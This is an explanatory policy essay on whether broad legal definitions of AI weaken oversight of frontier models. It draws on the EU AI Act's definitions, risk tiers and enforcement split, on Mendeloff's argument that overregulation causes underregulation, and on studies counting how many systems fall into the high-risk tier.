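# Do Broad Legal Definitions of AI Weaken Oversight of the Most Dangerous Systems?

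## How a legal definition of AI decides what a regulator watches

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) determines which machines and programs a law covers. These definitions began to matter in the early 2020s, when governments started writing laws about AI itself, rather than only about cars, medical devices or loans that involved computers. The term had no agreed meaning. People use it for chess programs, spam filters, software that reads medical scans, chatbots, and the few most capable current general-purpose models, which policy writers call frontier models. Lawmakers have to choose how many of these to cover. Some worry that a broad definition will keep regulators busy with harmless software while the most dangerous systems go unwatched. Others think a narrow definition would be the bigger mistake.

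Three decisions determine how a legal definition of AI affects what gets inspected. The law's drafters first set its scope, meaning the systems, firms or activities it applies to. They then attach duties, such as testing a product or keeping records, to some or all of what the law covers. Finally, the regulator decides whom to check. No regulator can look at everything, so its staff spend some of their time on triage, which means sorting covered systems to find the ones that deserve a full review.

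A broad legal definition need not lead to broad obligations or broad enforcement. A traffic code can count bicycles as vehicles, require insurance only from car owners, and let the police choose which roads to patrol. A cyclist can learn very little from the definition alone about how often the police will stop bicycles.

### When a definition is too wide or too narrow

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) explains two terms for badly fitting definitions that recur throughout this dispute. A definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the law's objective, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that do. A definition of AI wide enough to catch credit-scoring software would therefore be over-inclusive in a law against AI-assisted bioweapons but about right in a law against unfair lending.

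A single legal definition of AI can include harmless systems and exclude dangerous ones. If a law defines AI as any system able to achieve goals in the world, it covers game-playing programs, which need no regulator. It also excludes an autonomous vehicle that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because the vehicle fails at its goal, even though regulators have more reason to watch it than most systems. Schuett found existing definitions "highly over-inclusive" and vague, and concluded that policy makers should set a law's scope by naming the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that cause the risk they have in mind, instead of using the word AI.

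Schuett admits that the grading behind that conclusion is subjective. It is also based on what definitions cover, and coverage imposes little burden where no duty follows from it. A legislature can define AI broadly and attach heavy duties only to listed categories, which is known as tiering. A critic of a tiered law has to show that the duties, as well as the definition, apply to too many systems.

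### The definition in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 and amended in 2026, defines an "AI system" in Article 3(1) as, roughly, a machine-based system that operates with some independence from the people who use it and may or may not keep learning after release. To meet a stated or implied objective, such a system works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or digital surroundings.

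The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. Every computer program is machine-based, and learning after release is optional. A program that takes typed inputs and generates an output by itself is independent enough to qualify. Most of the exclusions come from the requirement that the system "infers" how to produce its outputs, which the Commission treats as indispensable. Machine learning meets this requirement, and so do some older techniques that reason from knowledge experts have written down, such as the early expert systems for medical diagnosis. No part of the definition depends on how powerful or dangerous a system is.

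Software that only carries out rules people wrote falls outside the definition. The Commission's guidelines also exclude ordinary database queries, dashboards that only display sales figures, and predictors that simply return a historical average. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the definition is interpreted.

In *EU*, a commentary on the guidelines, the law firm Linklaters objected that the Commission had excluded systems for "mathematical optimisation" from the definition of AI when many AI tools do little else. The firm doubted that the confusion matters much in practice, because the Act's serious obligations fall on a few narrow categories ("inch wide; mile deep") and the technology in those categories will usually be AI on any reading of the definition.

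### The tiers, and a separate chapter for general-purpose models

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices at the highest level, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and, from December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

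The tier below the bans is for high-risk AI systems. A system can qualify because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside assessor to check. It can also qualify because it serves a sensitive use listed in Annex III, in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and design their systems for human oversight.

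Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, so a regulator can have records to review even for an exempt system.

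The next level imposes transparency duties on a few kinds of systems, such as chatbots and generators of synthetic images. These duties mostly require companies to make clear that AI is involved. Everything else is minimal risk. The Commission's guidelines put the "vast majority" of AI systems in that group and describe them as free of any regulatory requirement under the Act, though the Act does include a light AI literacy duty, under which staff who work with these systems should understand them.

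General-purpose AI models fit none of these levels because the Commission's 2021 proposal ranked systems by their intended purpose. After ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, lawmakers had to fit models with no single purpose into that scheme, according to a set of histories by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues for the policy programme Aspen Digital. Parliament wanted public disclosures from the makers of all foundation models. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission proposed heavier burdens for the most capable models, and the final text has a similar tiered structure in a separate chapter.

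That chapter has its own definition of a general-purpose AI model, which is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. All providers of such models must document them, pass information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

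The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. A legislature could therefore narrow the definition of "AI system" considerably without removing any frontier model from the Act's chapter on models.

### Who enforces which part

The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models and must entrust the work to its AI Office, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Most other supervision belongs to national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale obey EU rules. The 2026 amendment changed this division, and the Commission's *Article 74* and *Article 75* pages show the current version.

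| What the Act covers | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions that include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice |
| AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| High-risk AI in products such as machinery or medical devices | Normally the national authority that already oversees the product |
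| High-risk AI that banks and other regulated financial firms use in their services | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| High-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts | Data protection authorities, or bodies that meet similar conditions |
| Most other AI systems | The market surveillance authority that each member state names |

This arrangement spreads the work over many bodies, and on paper it spares the AI Office from dealing with most ordinary software. But besides frontier models, the AI Office supervises the chatbots and assistants that frontier developers build on them, as well as AI features inside the largest platforms. National authorities can also add to its work. When one of them makes a reasoned request about a system in the AI Office's remit, the office must reply within four months on whether it will act. When a national investigation stalls because it lacks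 information about an underlying model, the office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

None of this obliges the AI Office to inspect any particular company. Under the amended Act, it may open an investigation into an AI system when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it may use its powers on its own initiative or after a complaint. A company can therefore have heavy duties under the Act and never be inspected.

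### Three systems under one law

A shop manager's spreadsheet that predicts next month's sales by averaging the past year's is AI under some definitions. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definition influenced many governments, described AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions influencing real environments, for objectives that people set. The spreadsheet fits this description because it makes a prediction that the manager uses to order stock. It is not AI under the EU AI Act, because the Commission excludes both standard spreadsheets without AI functions and store-demand forecasts that simply predict an average.

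If the manager then buys a forecasting tool whose model has learned complex patterns from sales, weather and holidays, that tool probably does meet the definition. Very little changes, since forecasting stock is not on the high-risk list. The main cost falls on the shop, which may have to pay someone to confirm that it has almost no legal obligations.

On its *Employment* page, the European Commission considers a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives recruiters a "top 5". It classes the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could lower the ranking of candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities. A program that only schedules interviews for the same recruiters is exempt as a narrow procedural task. The ranking tool's vendor will have to meet the full set of high-risk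 duties, which the EU has postponed to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A national authority will normally check compliance. It can demand the documentation and training data, and can ask for source code if those prove insufficient. If a frontier developer sells the ranking tool and has built it on its own model, the AI Office does the checking instead.

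The third system is a frontier model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties began in August 2025. For the first year the AI Office could not enforce them with fines and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. Since 2 August 2026 it can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

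A broad enough statute could cover the forecast, the ranking tool and the frontier model. Critics of broad laws claim that covering the first two reduces oversight of the third, because staff, money or political support goes to low-risk systems and the most dangerous ones get less. This claimed loss is called dilution here. Under the EU Act, the sales forecast can hardly cause dilution, since the shop has almost no duties for an inspector to check. The ranking tool is more likely to cause it, because its vendor has real obligations. Some authority has to hire people who understand machine learning to check them, and part of that work can fall to the AI Office. Whether this leaves less time for frontier models depends on how many people the office has and how it ranks its cases.

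## The case that broad definitions weaken oversight of frontier systems

The dilution argument rests on four premises:

1. A broad definition brings many low-risk systems under a law, and the law gives duties to the firms that make or use them.
2. Passing or enforcing those duties uses up something that oversight of frontier models also needs, such as expert staff or legislators' goodwill.
3. The supply of that thing does not grow enough to meet the extra demand.
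4. Whoever shares it out does not, or cannot, keep enough of it back for frontier models.

If all four hold, frontier models get weaker oversight than they would under a narrower law.

The claim that broad definitions weaken frontier oversight is hard to prove because it compares a broad law with a narrower one. A regulator can oversee frontier models badly for reasons unrelated to scope, such as low pay for engineers. A narrower law also helps only if the savings go to frontier oversight. If a legislature passes the narrower law and then funds half as many inspectors, frontier oversight does not improve.

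### What could run short

The argument depends heavily on what the harmless systems use up, and the most obvious candidate is inspectors' time. The person who reads the paperwork for a hiring tool and follows up complaints about it may be one of the few staff at the regulator who could also judge a frontier developer's safety tests. Frontier oversight is also slow. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that frontier rules begin mostly as broad principles, because the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are still young. They accept that principles take more resources to enforce than specific rules, and they want governments to build up regulators' capacity urgently. On their view, hours spent on a hiring tool reduce a capacity that is already too small.

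A broad definition can erode political support for oversight before enforcement begins. A bill that covers only frontier developers has few natural opponents, but one that also covers banks, recruiters and software vendors gives thousands of firms that build nothing dangerous a reason to fight it. Legislators who have spent a year on that fight may drop the bill or refuse to take up another. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) makes this version of the argument. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, wanted rules on catastrophic risks to be "as surgical as possible" and feared that people would come to associate the necessary rules with "burdensome or illogical" ones. It has a stake in the question because it sells models to the kinds of businesses that a broad law would burden, though it was also asking for enforceable rules that would apply to itself.

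A broad law can also impose weaker duties. If every covered firm has the same obligations, legislators have to choose ones that the least risky firm can bear. A shop that uses software to forecast its sales cannot pay outside experts to spend weeks attacking the system. A uniform law will therefore probably require something cheaper, such as a written risk assessment, and the frontier developer will have to do no more than the shop. The usual reply is that a law can set different duties for different tiers of firms.

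Finally, a broad definition can make legal coverage less informative, even if the regulator has all the staff it wants. When a law lists only ten companies, journalists, insurers and the companies' own boards have a reason to ask what those companies are doing. They learn almost nothing about a company from its place on a list of ten thousand.

### The older argument about toxic chemicals

The idea that regulating too much can lead to regulating too little comes from a dispute over toxic chemicals in the United States. John Mendeloff, in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), asked why two federal agencies had controlled so few dangerous substances. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding. It had yet to act on over thirty other limits recommended by the government's own research institute. The Environmental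 Protection Agency had controlled four hazardous air pollutants and had another 36 chemicals under study with no regulation in sight.

Mendeloff thought strictness was one of several causes, along with a shortage of good staff. OSHA usually looked for the strictest limit that would hold up in court, then needed a mass of evidence to defend it to judges and White House reviewers. Industry sued over every major OSHA rule except a 1977 limit on the chemical acrylonitrile, which did not push exposure as low as technology allowed. The EPA put off a limit on vinyl chloride for almost three years after scientists discovered that it causes cancer in humans. The law, read literally, might have forced the agency to close the industries involved.

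He also suspected that politicians work with an unstated "regulatory budget". He thought many people who would let the government make an industry spend $1 billion a year to prevent 100 fatal cancers would balk at making it spend $100 billion to prevent 10,000, although the cost per cancer prevented is the same. If such a ceiling exists, a regulator will struggle to be strict and cover a lot at the same time.

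Mendeloff later published *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation: How Overregulation Causes Underregulation at OSHA* (1988). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein included the same pattern among the self-defeating strategies in *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990), but paid more attention to the choice an official faces. Congress often requires an agency that regulates a substance to do so severely, with little regard for cost, yet leaves the agency wide freedom over whether to regulate it. An official who finds the required controls absurdly expensive can avoid them by leaving the substance alone. A statute that Congress wrote to maximize protection can therefore leave many substances with no controls.

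Mendeloff and Sunstein, who were not writing about definitions, give examples in which heavy duties kept the number of regulated substances small. Critics of broad AI laws fear the reverse, that covering many systems will keep the duties light or leave inspectors too busy. Both can happen if strictness and coverage compete for the same limited resources.

Mendeloff's remedy is awkward for anyone who borrows his argument, because he wanted agencies to cover more substances and regulate each one less strictly. In his example, an agency goes from issuing one new standard a year that cuts exposure by 95% to issuing five that each cut exposure by 50%. He thought it highly likely that the five would prevent deaths at a lower average cost.

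Whether that advice carries over to AI depends on how unevenly the harm is spread. Suppose that harm falls in proportion to exposure, that four of the five substances each do one unit of harm, and that the worst one does *h* units. Regulating only the worst one removes 0.95*h*, while regulating all five removes 0.5(*h* + 4). The broad approach therefore prevents more harm when *h* is below about 4.4, and regulating only the worst substance prevents more when *h* is above that. People who worry about catastrophes from frontier models generally think that *h* is enormous. Harm can be that concentrated, according to one of Mendeloff's own figures. The asbestos standard accounted for almost 90% of the cancer deaths that analysts expected five OSHA standards to prevent, at a small fraction of the others' cost per death prevented.

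Mendeloff admitted that he had only weak evidence that strict rules had deprived the public of large health benefits. In *Not so paradoxical*, Shapiro and McGarity (1991) also rejected his explanation. They argued that employers fight modest rules as well as strict ones because delay saves them money, so gentler standards would not reduce opposition much. They thought Congress should instead make it easier for OSHA to win when industry sues. If frontier developers behave like those employers, they will fight a narrow law about as hard as a broad one.

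### Complaints about cost

Many critics of broad AI definitions do not argue that breadth dilutes oversight of the most dangerous systems. In *More Than Meets The AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) criticized the first draft of the EU AI Act. The draft defined AI by a list of techniques that included logic-based and statistical methods, and they argued that this covered most software. One of their examples was a school that uses an Excel macro to check whether an applicant's postcode lies in its catchment area. Because the macro applies logical rules and helps decide admissions, they thought the school would have to meet the full set of high-risk duties.

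The final Act dropped the list of techniques and probably wouldn't cover the macro, which only follows rules that people wrote. Other examples were doubtful even under the 2021 draft. Barczentewicz and Mueller counted a tool that helps a bank's call-centre staff find customer records as high-risk, but the draft's entry on banking was about systems that judge people's creditworthiness.

They objected to the Act's cost, citing their think tank's estimate that it would cost the European economy more than €30 billion over five years, and a figure of up to €400,000 for a company that had to build its compliance systems from scratch. They feared that small firms would stop making or buying the tools the Act covered. They did not argue that regulators would have less time for dangerous systems, and the 2021 draft had no chapter on frontier models that a broad definition could have weakened.

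Later critics have mostly repeated the point about burden. Patrick Grady, writing for the same think tank in 2023, objected that the Act's definition "penalizes technologies that do not pose novel risks". Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, told a working group of the US House of Representatives that overly broad definitions often catch basic spreadsheet analysis and common marketing analytics, and that small firms would suffer disproportionately. Stout adds that precise definitions would help target regulatory efforts, which comes close to the dilution argument, but he does not develop the point.

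Schuett objects to broad definitions on legal grounds. The EU's treaties forbid the Union to go further than its objectives require, so a law that burdens harmless systems is disproportionate even if inspectors have plenty of time to enforce it. After the Commission published its draft, Schuett revised his paper and concluded that the draft was less exposed to this objection than it looked. He called its definition of AI an "empty shell" because the lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined which systems it regulated. His own sample clause avoids the word AI and covers facial recognition systems for law enforcement that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning). For future systems with human-level general abilities, he would rely more on capabilities, such as the ability to keep improving themselves.

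A law can be too broad even if it avoids the term "AI", as Schuett's own grading shows. A law that covers every machine able to act on the physical world includes vending machines as well as industrial robots.

Critics also complain about uncertainty and timing. The Good Science Project's *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing*, an essay by a former regulatory lawyer, points out that Microsoft Word's old autocorrect counts as AI under the definition in US federal law, because it makes recommendations. The essay predicts lawsuits until courts narrow such definitions, but it concedes that California's proposed frontier bill and the EU's rules on frontier models used much narrower ones. Laws written too early can create compliance work of little value, whether they are broad or narrow. Looking back in 2026 on the company's worries of 2023 and 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this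 might well have happened with a law written then, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take.

Complaints about the cost of compliance and complaints about diluted oversight call for different remedies. Lighter duties or later deadlines for small firms would address cost, while staff and money reserved for frontier models would address dilution. The two concerns can even conflict, since a regulator with too few people to inspect anyone is bad for frontier oversight but a relief to a firm that dreads inspection. Compliance costs can lead to dilution if firms sue and tie up the agency's lawyers, as OSHA's opponents did, or lobby until legislators lose interest. Evidence that compliance is expensive does not by itself show that either will happen.

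### A frontier category that grows

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado criticizes the legal definition of a frontier model, rather than the definition of AI. Several US laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration first used the figure in 2023, but the research group Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models could not cause a catastrophe, and adds that it "dilutes the distinction" between frontier models and the many other capable systems.

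Suppose ten models deserve close watching. If the category holds 30 models, an official who picks one at random has a one-in-three chance of picking one of the ten. If the category grows to 200 and still only ten deserve close watching, the chance falls to one in twenty.

But the category may not stay at ten models. Maldonado also observes that developers are learning to get the same capability from less training compute. If that continues, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025, and the category might hold 200 models because 200 models are dangerous. It would then be too wide for a law meant to cover the most capable models of the day, but perhaps about right for a law meant to cover any model that could do catastrophic harm.

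| Source | Main complaint about breadth | Does it involve dilution? |
|---|---|---|
| Barczentewicz and Mueller | Cost to firms, especially small ones | No |
| Grady | Burden on technologies without new risks | No |
| Schuett | Disproportionate and vague law | No |
| Good Science Project | Lawsuits over vague terms | No |
| Stout | Cost to small firms | Only a passing remark about targeting |
| Center for Data Innovation (Maldonado) | Cost to developers of low-risk models | Yes, through a weaker signal |
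| Anthropic | Lost support for rules on catastrophic risk | Yes, through politics |

The argument that broad definitions spread inspectors' time too thin is the easiest to picture, but none of these critics rests the case on it. The evidence for it comes from other fields.

### Can a regulator rank its cases?

A natural reply to the dilution argument is that a regulator can start with the worst cases. OSHA eventually did. It adopted more than 4,000 general safety standards in its first year, and critics accused it of zealously policing rules that had nothing to do with real hazards. Levin, in *Politics and Polarity* (1979), described how the agency then deleted about 1,000 trivial rules and moved its inspections towards high-hazard workplaces. The EU's AI Office can also set priorities. A legislature that gives a regulator ten times as many firms to watch can also give it more staff and let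 it charge those firms fees. The sums need not be large. Mendeloff estimated that doubling or tripling the standard-setting budgets of OSHA and the EPA's toxic-substances work would take at most about $100 million. A broad law might leave the frontier team better off if it creates an agency large enough to recruit and keep rare specialists.

The argument about inspectors' hours therefore holds only if low-risk systems create work that officials cannot skip. Data protection law creates work of this kind. EDRi's *Budget cuts incapacitate Austrian DPA* reports that Austria's data protection authority, faced with a shrinking budget, decided to concentrate on complaints, which the law obliges it to handle, and to open its own investigations only when someone outside supplies concrete grounds to suspect a serious violation. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, was campaigning against the cuts.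 Because the cuts prompted the change, the case does not show that a broad law caused the shortage, but it does show that an authority's own investigations are cut before mandatory work when staff are short. An AI regulator would face the same pressure if its statute required it to answer every complaint or review every registration.

Ranking also takes time, because an official has to learn something about a system before deciding that it can wait. Mendeloff acknowledged that his own idea of screening hazards before regulating them would have needed extra resources.

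The argument assumes that overseeing harmless systems takes staff away from overseeing dangerous ones. In the EU, national authorities and the AI Office split the work, so this happens mainly where their responsibilities overlap, such as when a frontier developer builds a hiring tool on its own model. The argument is stronger for a country or US state that gives all the work to one small office.

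The argument also requires budgets to lag behind scope, as they have in European data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, and it gave national authorities more tasks and stronger powers. *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* (2024), from the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA), reports that most of these authorities have too few staff for a growing workload and large numbers of complaints. FRA relied on the authorities' own accounts, which may overstate the shortage. Still, Mendeloff gave a good reason to expect the lag. Legislators vote on money every year, so a promise of future staff is much easier to break than a statute is to repeal.

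Ranking cases and increasing budgets don't help a law win political support, because that fight happens before the regulator has any cases. The argument that broad definitions weaken political support holds only if the damage comes from firms that build nothing dangerous, and if those firms would stay out of the fight over a narrower bill. Colorado's AI law and the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules are the obvious cases to check for this. The claim that broad laws end up with softer duties holds only if legislators give every covered firm the same duties or bargain over all the tiers at once, so that a concession to small firms also reduces the duties of frontier developers.

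If a law has a separate, narrower category for the most dangerous AI systems, a broad definition of AI doesn't make those systems harder to identify. The EU Act has such a category for models with systemic risk, so an insurer or a journalist can ignore the broader definition. Under such a law, dangerous systems can become harder to identify only if the frontier category itself grows too broad, as Maldonado expects.

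## The case for defining AI broadly

Critics who worry about dilution usually mean frontier models by "the most dangerous systems." Many defenders of a broad definition object that fairly simple software can also deprive someone of a job, a loan or a welfare payment. They also argue that a broad law is harder for firms to evade, that it builds public bodies frontier oversight will need later, and that more groups will defend it.

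### Simple systems can do serious harm

Logistic regression is a decades-old statistical method that gives each fact about a person, such as income or years in a job, a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses it as an example of a simple model that can discriminate severely when a bank or an employer relies on it. Rules that applied only above a compute threshold would miss such a model because it needs very little computing power. The paper recommends that regulators set the scope of fairness rules by how severe the harm is, how many people it reaches, who bears it and whether they had a choice.

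In January 2025, about twenty civil society groups asked the European Commission to state in its forthcoming guidelines on the definition of AI that comparatively simple systems count as AI. Their joint statement, AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, cites SyRI, software that the Dutch government used to flag people as likely to commit benefit fraud. The groups said SyRI looked simple and explainable but had devastating consequences, especially for migrants and racialised people. A Dutch court stopped the government from using it in 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The case supports the claim that simple software can be dangerous, but it also suggests that courts can address some of the danger without an AI law.

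The Commission's guidelines disappointed these groups' allies. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected that the Commission had excluded some techniques partly because people have used them for many years, and others because "a basic statistical learning rule" could match their performance. Neither test has much to do with harm, since an old lending formula can be as unfair as a new one.

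If simple systems can be among the most dangerous, an inspector who spends a week on a lending formula has not been distracted from dangerous systems. Critics can still reply that the harms differ enormously in size, since nobody expects a lending formula to help build a bioweapon. By the calculation based on Mendeloff's figures, a regulator should concentrate on the worst hazard once it is a few times worse than the others. Defenders of broad definitions often answer that discrimination is happening now, while catastrophes from frontier models are still a forecast. The two sides disagree about probabilities, which a legal definition cannot settle.

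### Renaming a product to escape the law

Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* summarizes an essay that Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology there, wrote for *Wired* in March 2022. The European Parliament was then discussing the draft AI Act, and some people wanted to limit its definition of AI to "complex" machine learning or to reasoning that people ordinarily consider intelligent. Bryson warned that this could leave systems without oversight.

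If a definition uses a word like "complex", a vendor can argue that its product doesn't qualify, and the vendor knows far more about the product than the regulator does. AlgorithmWatch and its partners worried about a more practical way to avoid the rules, which is to turn an AI system into a rule-based one that does the same job with the same risks. Suppose a town council trains a model on past fraud cases, and the model learns that claimants with three particular features are often worth investigating. A programmer can copy that pattern into an if-then rule and delete the model. The new program flags the same people, but it probably falls outside the EU definition because it only carries out a rule that a person wrote.

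The 2021 draft of the Act would have covered the council's new fraud rule under the same list of techniques that Barczentewicz and Mueller thought would cover a school's Excel macro. The rule and the macro are technically the same kind of program, so a definition based on technique has to cover both or neither. A legislature that wants to cover only the fraud rule has to separate them by what people use them for, as the Act's risk tiers do.

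Bryson preferred a simple, broad definition, expecting it to encourage AI that is clear and easy to maintain, presumably because developers would gain no legal advantage from choosing one technique over another. But according to the Hertie School, Bryson also thought that an overly broad definition might fail to address important applications and "might push companies and governments to use the second-best system. Or third." For example, a hospital might buy a worse diagnostic tool to avoid weeks of paperwork for a good one.

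Four lawyers and legal scholars went much further in Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?*, written soon after the Commission published its draft in 2021. They agreed with critics that the definition was so wide it covered calculators, and said that Europe risked becoming "the world's laughingstock". But they wanted to drop the word AI altogether, apply the law to all digital technology and use its risk levels to determine which rules apply. Nobody could then avoid the law by claiming that a product is not AI.

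Even if a broad definition stops vendors from claiming that their products aren't AI, they could still benefit from careful wording. In a tiered law, they gain much more by avoiding the heavily regulated tier than by avoiding the definition. The vendor of a tool that ranks job applicants has little reason to deny that the tool is AI if the vendor can persuade the authorities that the ranking is a narrow procedural task. Bryson and the civil society groups were also predicting what firms might do, so evidence that firms actually relabel their products has to come from laws already in force.

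### Institutions that could turn to frontier models

A regulator needs legal powers, trained staff and information before it can oversee anyone. Defenders of a broad law argue that it creates all three early, because ordinary products need checking now. In the impact assessment published with its 2021 proposal, the European Commission described how oversight would work. National authorities would follow up complaints, audit systems on site or remotely, and ban products that stayed dangerous. Member states would have to give these authorities enough money and expertise. Companies would register stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database that the authorities and the public could search.

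Defenders of a broad definition argue that an authority gets better at enforcement with practice. Inspectors who have spent two years making reluctant vendors hand over documents will know how to word a demand, protect trade secrets and defend an order in court. A body that watches only ten frontier developers would handle few cases, and its first serious legal fight might be against one of the richest companies in the world. Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, called the finished Act "a good addition to our capacity for regulation", but Bryson advised on it from its earliest stages and is not a neutral judge.

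Legal and administrative skills learned from ordinary AI cases probably carry over to the most dangerous systems better than technical skills do. Someone who can test a hiring tool for bias may not know how to judge whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen. In the EU, the experience also builds up in the wrong place, because the people who learn from ordinary cases mostly work for national authorities, not the AI Office. The AI Office gets some of this practice from the products that frontier developers build on their own models, but it may not have the staff to make use of that experience.

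Information from overseeing ordinary AI products may carry over to frontier models more easily than the skills regulators gain. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups, examined 111 companies that build generative AI products and classed 14 as high-risk and 66 as having only transparency duties. It also reports that German startups increasingly depend on general-purpose models from outside the EU. A register of the high-risk products, together with reports of serious incidents, could show the AI Office where people use a particular frontier model and how it fails in practice. If the law covered only frontier developers, the AI Office would have to rely more on what those developers chose to notice.

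A broad mandate can also cause an institution to fail before it does anything useful. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) describes a task force that New York's city council created in 2017 to address the city's use of AI. The members could not agree on which "automated decision systems" to include, and one city agency complained that the definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had given up its original aims and was only trying to define which systems should be overseen. The EU avoided this problem by writing the definition into the statute, so its regulators did not have to agree on one before starting work.

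### More groups with a reason to defend the law

Anthropic argued that a broad law turns harmless firms into political opponents. Defenders of broad definitions say it also creates supporters. A law about catastrophic risks from a few models would mean little to most consumer groups or trade unions, but one that also covers hiring, schools and welfare gives them a reason to defend it.

When the European Commission was considering whether to delay or reopen the AI Act, 43 organisations and nine individuals signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The signatories included the consumer organisation BEUC, the European Disability Forum, a federation of public service unions, the children's charity 5Rights and the AI governance non-profit The Future Society. They also addressed the most capable models, complaining that industry had too much influence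 over the code of practice for general-purpose models. They urged the AI Office to set up an advisory forum that the Act requires.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules anyway. In 2026, while the amendment was still under negotiation, forty organisations signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which defends the registration of AI systems, safeguards for medical AI and the powers of bodies that protect fundamental rights. It does not mention general-purpose models, though this may only be because the amendment threatened other parts of the Act more. Still, the omission suggests a weakness in the coalition argument, because groups that join for the sake of hiring and welfare rules will spend most of their effort defending those rules. Frontier oversight benefits from being in the same statute if opponents have to attack the whole thing at once, but much less if legislators can amend one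 chapter at a time.

### Tiering and the size of the heavy tier

None of this resolves the complaint about inspectors' time. The usual response is to sort systems into tiers, so a lot depends on how many end up in the most heavily regulated one.

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that applying the full set of duties to every AI application would cost companies up to about €3 billion by 2025, while limiting them to high-risk applications would cost €100 million to €500 million. In the public consultation beforehand, 42.5% of respondents supported this limit and 30.6% had doubts. Most civil society organisations that took a position opposed it, so some of the strongest supporters of broad coverage rejected the feature that defends a broad law against the charge of diluting oversight.

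The lower cost figure depends on the Commission's estimate that "no more than 5% to 15%" of applications would be high-risk. This estimate was close to a guess because, as the Commission admitted, legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. The Commission chose a small number because the category was meant for exceptional cases.

Later counts are higher. For *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, used the draft texts of the Act to sort 106 systems for ordinary company functions such as marketing, purchasing and personnel. It classed 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, and could not decide about the other 42. If all the unclear systems turned out to be high-risk, the share would rise from 18% to 58%. The initiative's non-profit, the appliedAI Institute for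 Europe, later added 535 systems that a German university had sorted and published the combined results in its *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The institute's 2026 study of startups is the newest large count and the only one based on the final Act.

| Source | What it covers | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | Estimate for all AI applications | 5% to 15% | Not estimated |
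| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 systems for company functions | 18% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2024 | 641 systems, including those 106 | Almost 30% | About 10% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 628 German startups | 25% of the 559 it could classify | 11% |

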